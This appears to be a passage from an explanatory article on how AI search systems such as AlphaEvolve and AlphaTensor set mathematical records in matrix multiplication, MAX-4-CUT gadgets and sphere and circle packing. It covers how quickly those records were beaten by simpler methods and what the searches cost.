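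AlphaEvolve contributed a *gadget*, a small network that converts pieces of a problem already known to be hard into pieces of MAX-4-CUT. The gadget has 19 nodes, and some links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. AlphaEvolve also made the checking program 10,000 times faster, but Nagda and colleagues verified the final gadget with the original slow method.

Assigning nodes to the four groups at random cuts three quarters of the links on average, so the true threshold can't be below 0.75 (unless all NP-hard problems have fast solutions). Better algorithms narrow the range further. The 0.987 bound is only a year old, so it is too early to call it a lasting record.

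Other AI results have little or no room for improvement. Nagda and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to find special networks with as many as 163 nodes, where earlier computer searches had stopped at 10. These networks, together with a new algorithm developed without AI, made the upper and lower bounds on a related question agree to the third decimal place.

AlphaTensor's method for multiplying an n×n skew-symmetric matrix by a vector uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as earlier methods for large n. Fawzi and colleagues worked out the formula from AlphaTensor's solutions for small n and proved that no method can lower the leading term, n²/2. Later work can therefore save only a share of the multiplications that becomes negligible as n grows.

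### What the quick defeats say about AI search

Some specialists saw AlphaTensor as one more search program. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that it was "another tool" and that she felt it was "a little overhyped". Kauers pointed out that finding matrix schemes is a combinatorial problem that suits computer searches, with or without human assistance. He would be more impressed by a qualitatively new algorithmic idea.

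Gideoni and his colleagues make a related criticism, that developers of systems like AlphaEvolve rarely compare them with simple methods. They tested two such methods. One asks a language model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring the good ones, and asks for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat AlphaEvolve's original result on four of nine problems.

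Of those four results, only the one for 26 circles is a gain. The other three are ties, because Gideoni and his colleagues treat values within about one part in 100,000 as equal. On the other five problems, neither simple method matched the record that people had set before AlphaEvolve. In 11 dimensions, for example, both placed 438 spheres, compared with the earlier record of 592 and AlphaEvolve's 593.

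All five of those AlphaEvolve records have since been beaten. A record can therefore be beaten within days even if cheap methods fall far short of it, so a quick defeat doesn't show that the AI result was easy to get. However, the budgets were probably very unequal. DeepMind has not disclosed what most of AlphaEvolve's runs cost. AlphaEvolve may also have had more expert advice in its prompts, which matters a good deal. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle-packing total in all three runs when its prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

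Defenders of the AI systems value them partly for the later work they prompted. Josh Alman, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called AlphaTensor "a proof of concept for something that could become a breakthrough". Littman expected more surprises like the second 47-multiplication scheme, and Alhussein Fawzi, who led the AlphaTensor work, agreed there was much room for improvement.

The methods are also general. AlphaTensor used one trained system for all its matrix formats. When its developers changed the score to running time, it found 4×4 block schemes that used as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice but ran faster on particular chips. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's gains, but argue that its advantage is scale, because they usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare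 a new problem. Some of its constructions also came closer to the new ideas that Kauers asked for. One, on Nikodym sets, which are studied in geometry over finite number systems, inspired a separate paper by Tao.

Two conventional searches did not use the AI results, so they roughly test whether people needed those results. Kauers and Moosbauer's search, which started from the standard method for multiplying 5×5 matrices, did slightly worse than AlphaTensor. Boyer and Li's search did better than AlphaEvolve's first result.

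### What the searches cost

| Search | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, all formats with sides up to five | 64 processor cores for training and 1,600 game-playing processes, for a week |
| Kauers and Moosbauer, from 96 to 95 | Seconds |
| Kauers and Moosbauer, 47 from the usual method | A week of computing |
| Medley and colleagues, 47 from the usual method | 40 seconds on average on one graphics processor |
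| AlphaEvolve, beating the 2009 bound on the first autocorrelation inequality | A few dollars of model use |
| TTT-Discover, one problem | About $500 |
| Simple methods, one problem | $20 and 1–3 hours |
| ShinkaEvolve, one problem | $20 and about 10 hours |
| Gerbicz, first bound above AlphaEvolve's | Under a second on one processor core |

AlphaTensor used by far the most computing in the table, but its week of computing covered many formats. Kauers and Moosbauer's few seconds of computing covered a single format and started from a scheme AlphaTensor had already found. Medley and colleagues had the benefit of four more years of work on flip graphs and knew that 47 multiplications was possible.

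Whether a cheaper model saves money depends on the problem. On the first autocorrelation inequality, Georgiev and colleagues needed about twice as many calls with a cheap model as with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per unit of text, so the search cost far less with the cheap model. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Running more searches in parallel found good solutions sooner but took more calls in total.

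These figures leave out people's time, which may be the larger part of the effort. For example, they don't include the work of finding Gerbicz's formula or reformulating the uncertainty inequality.
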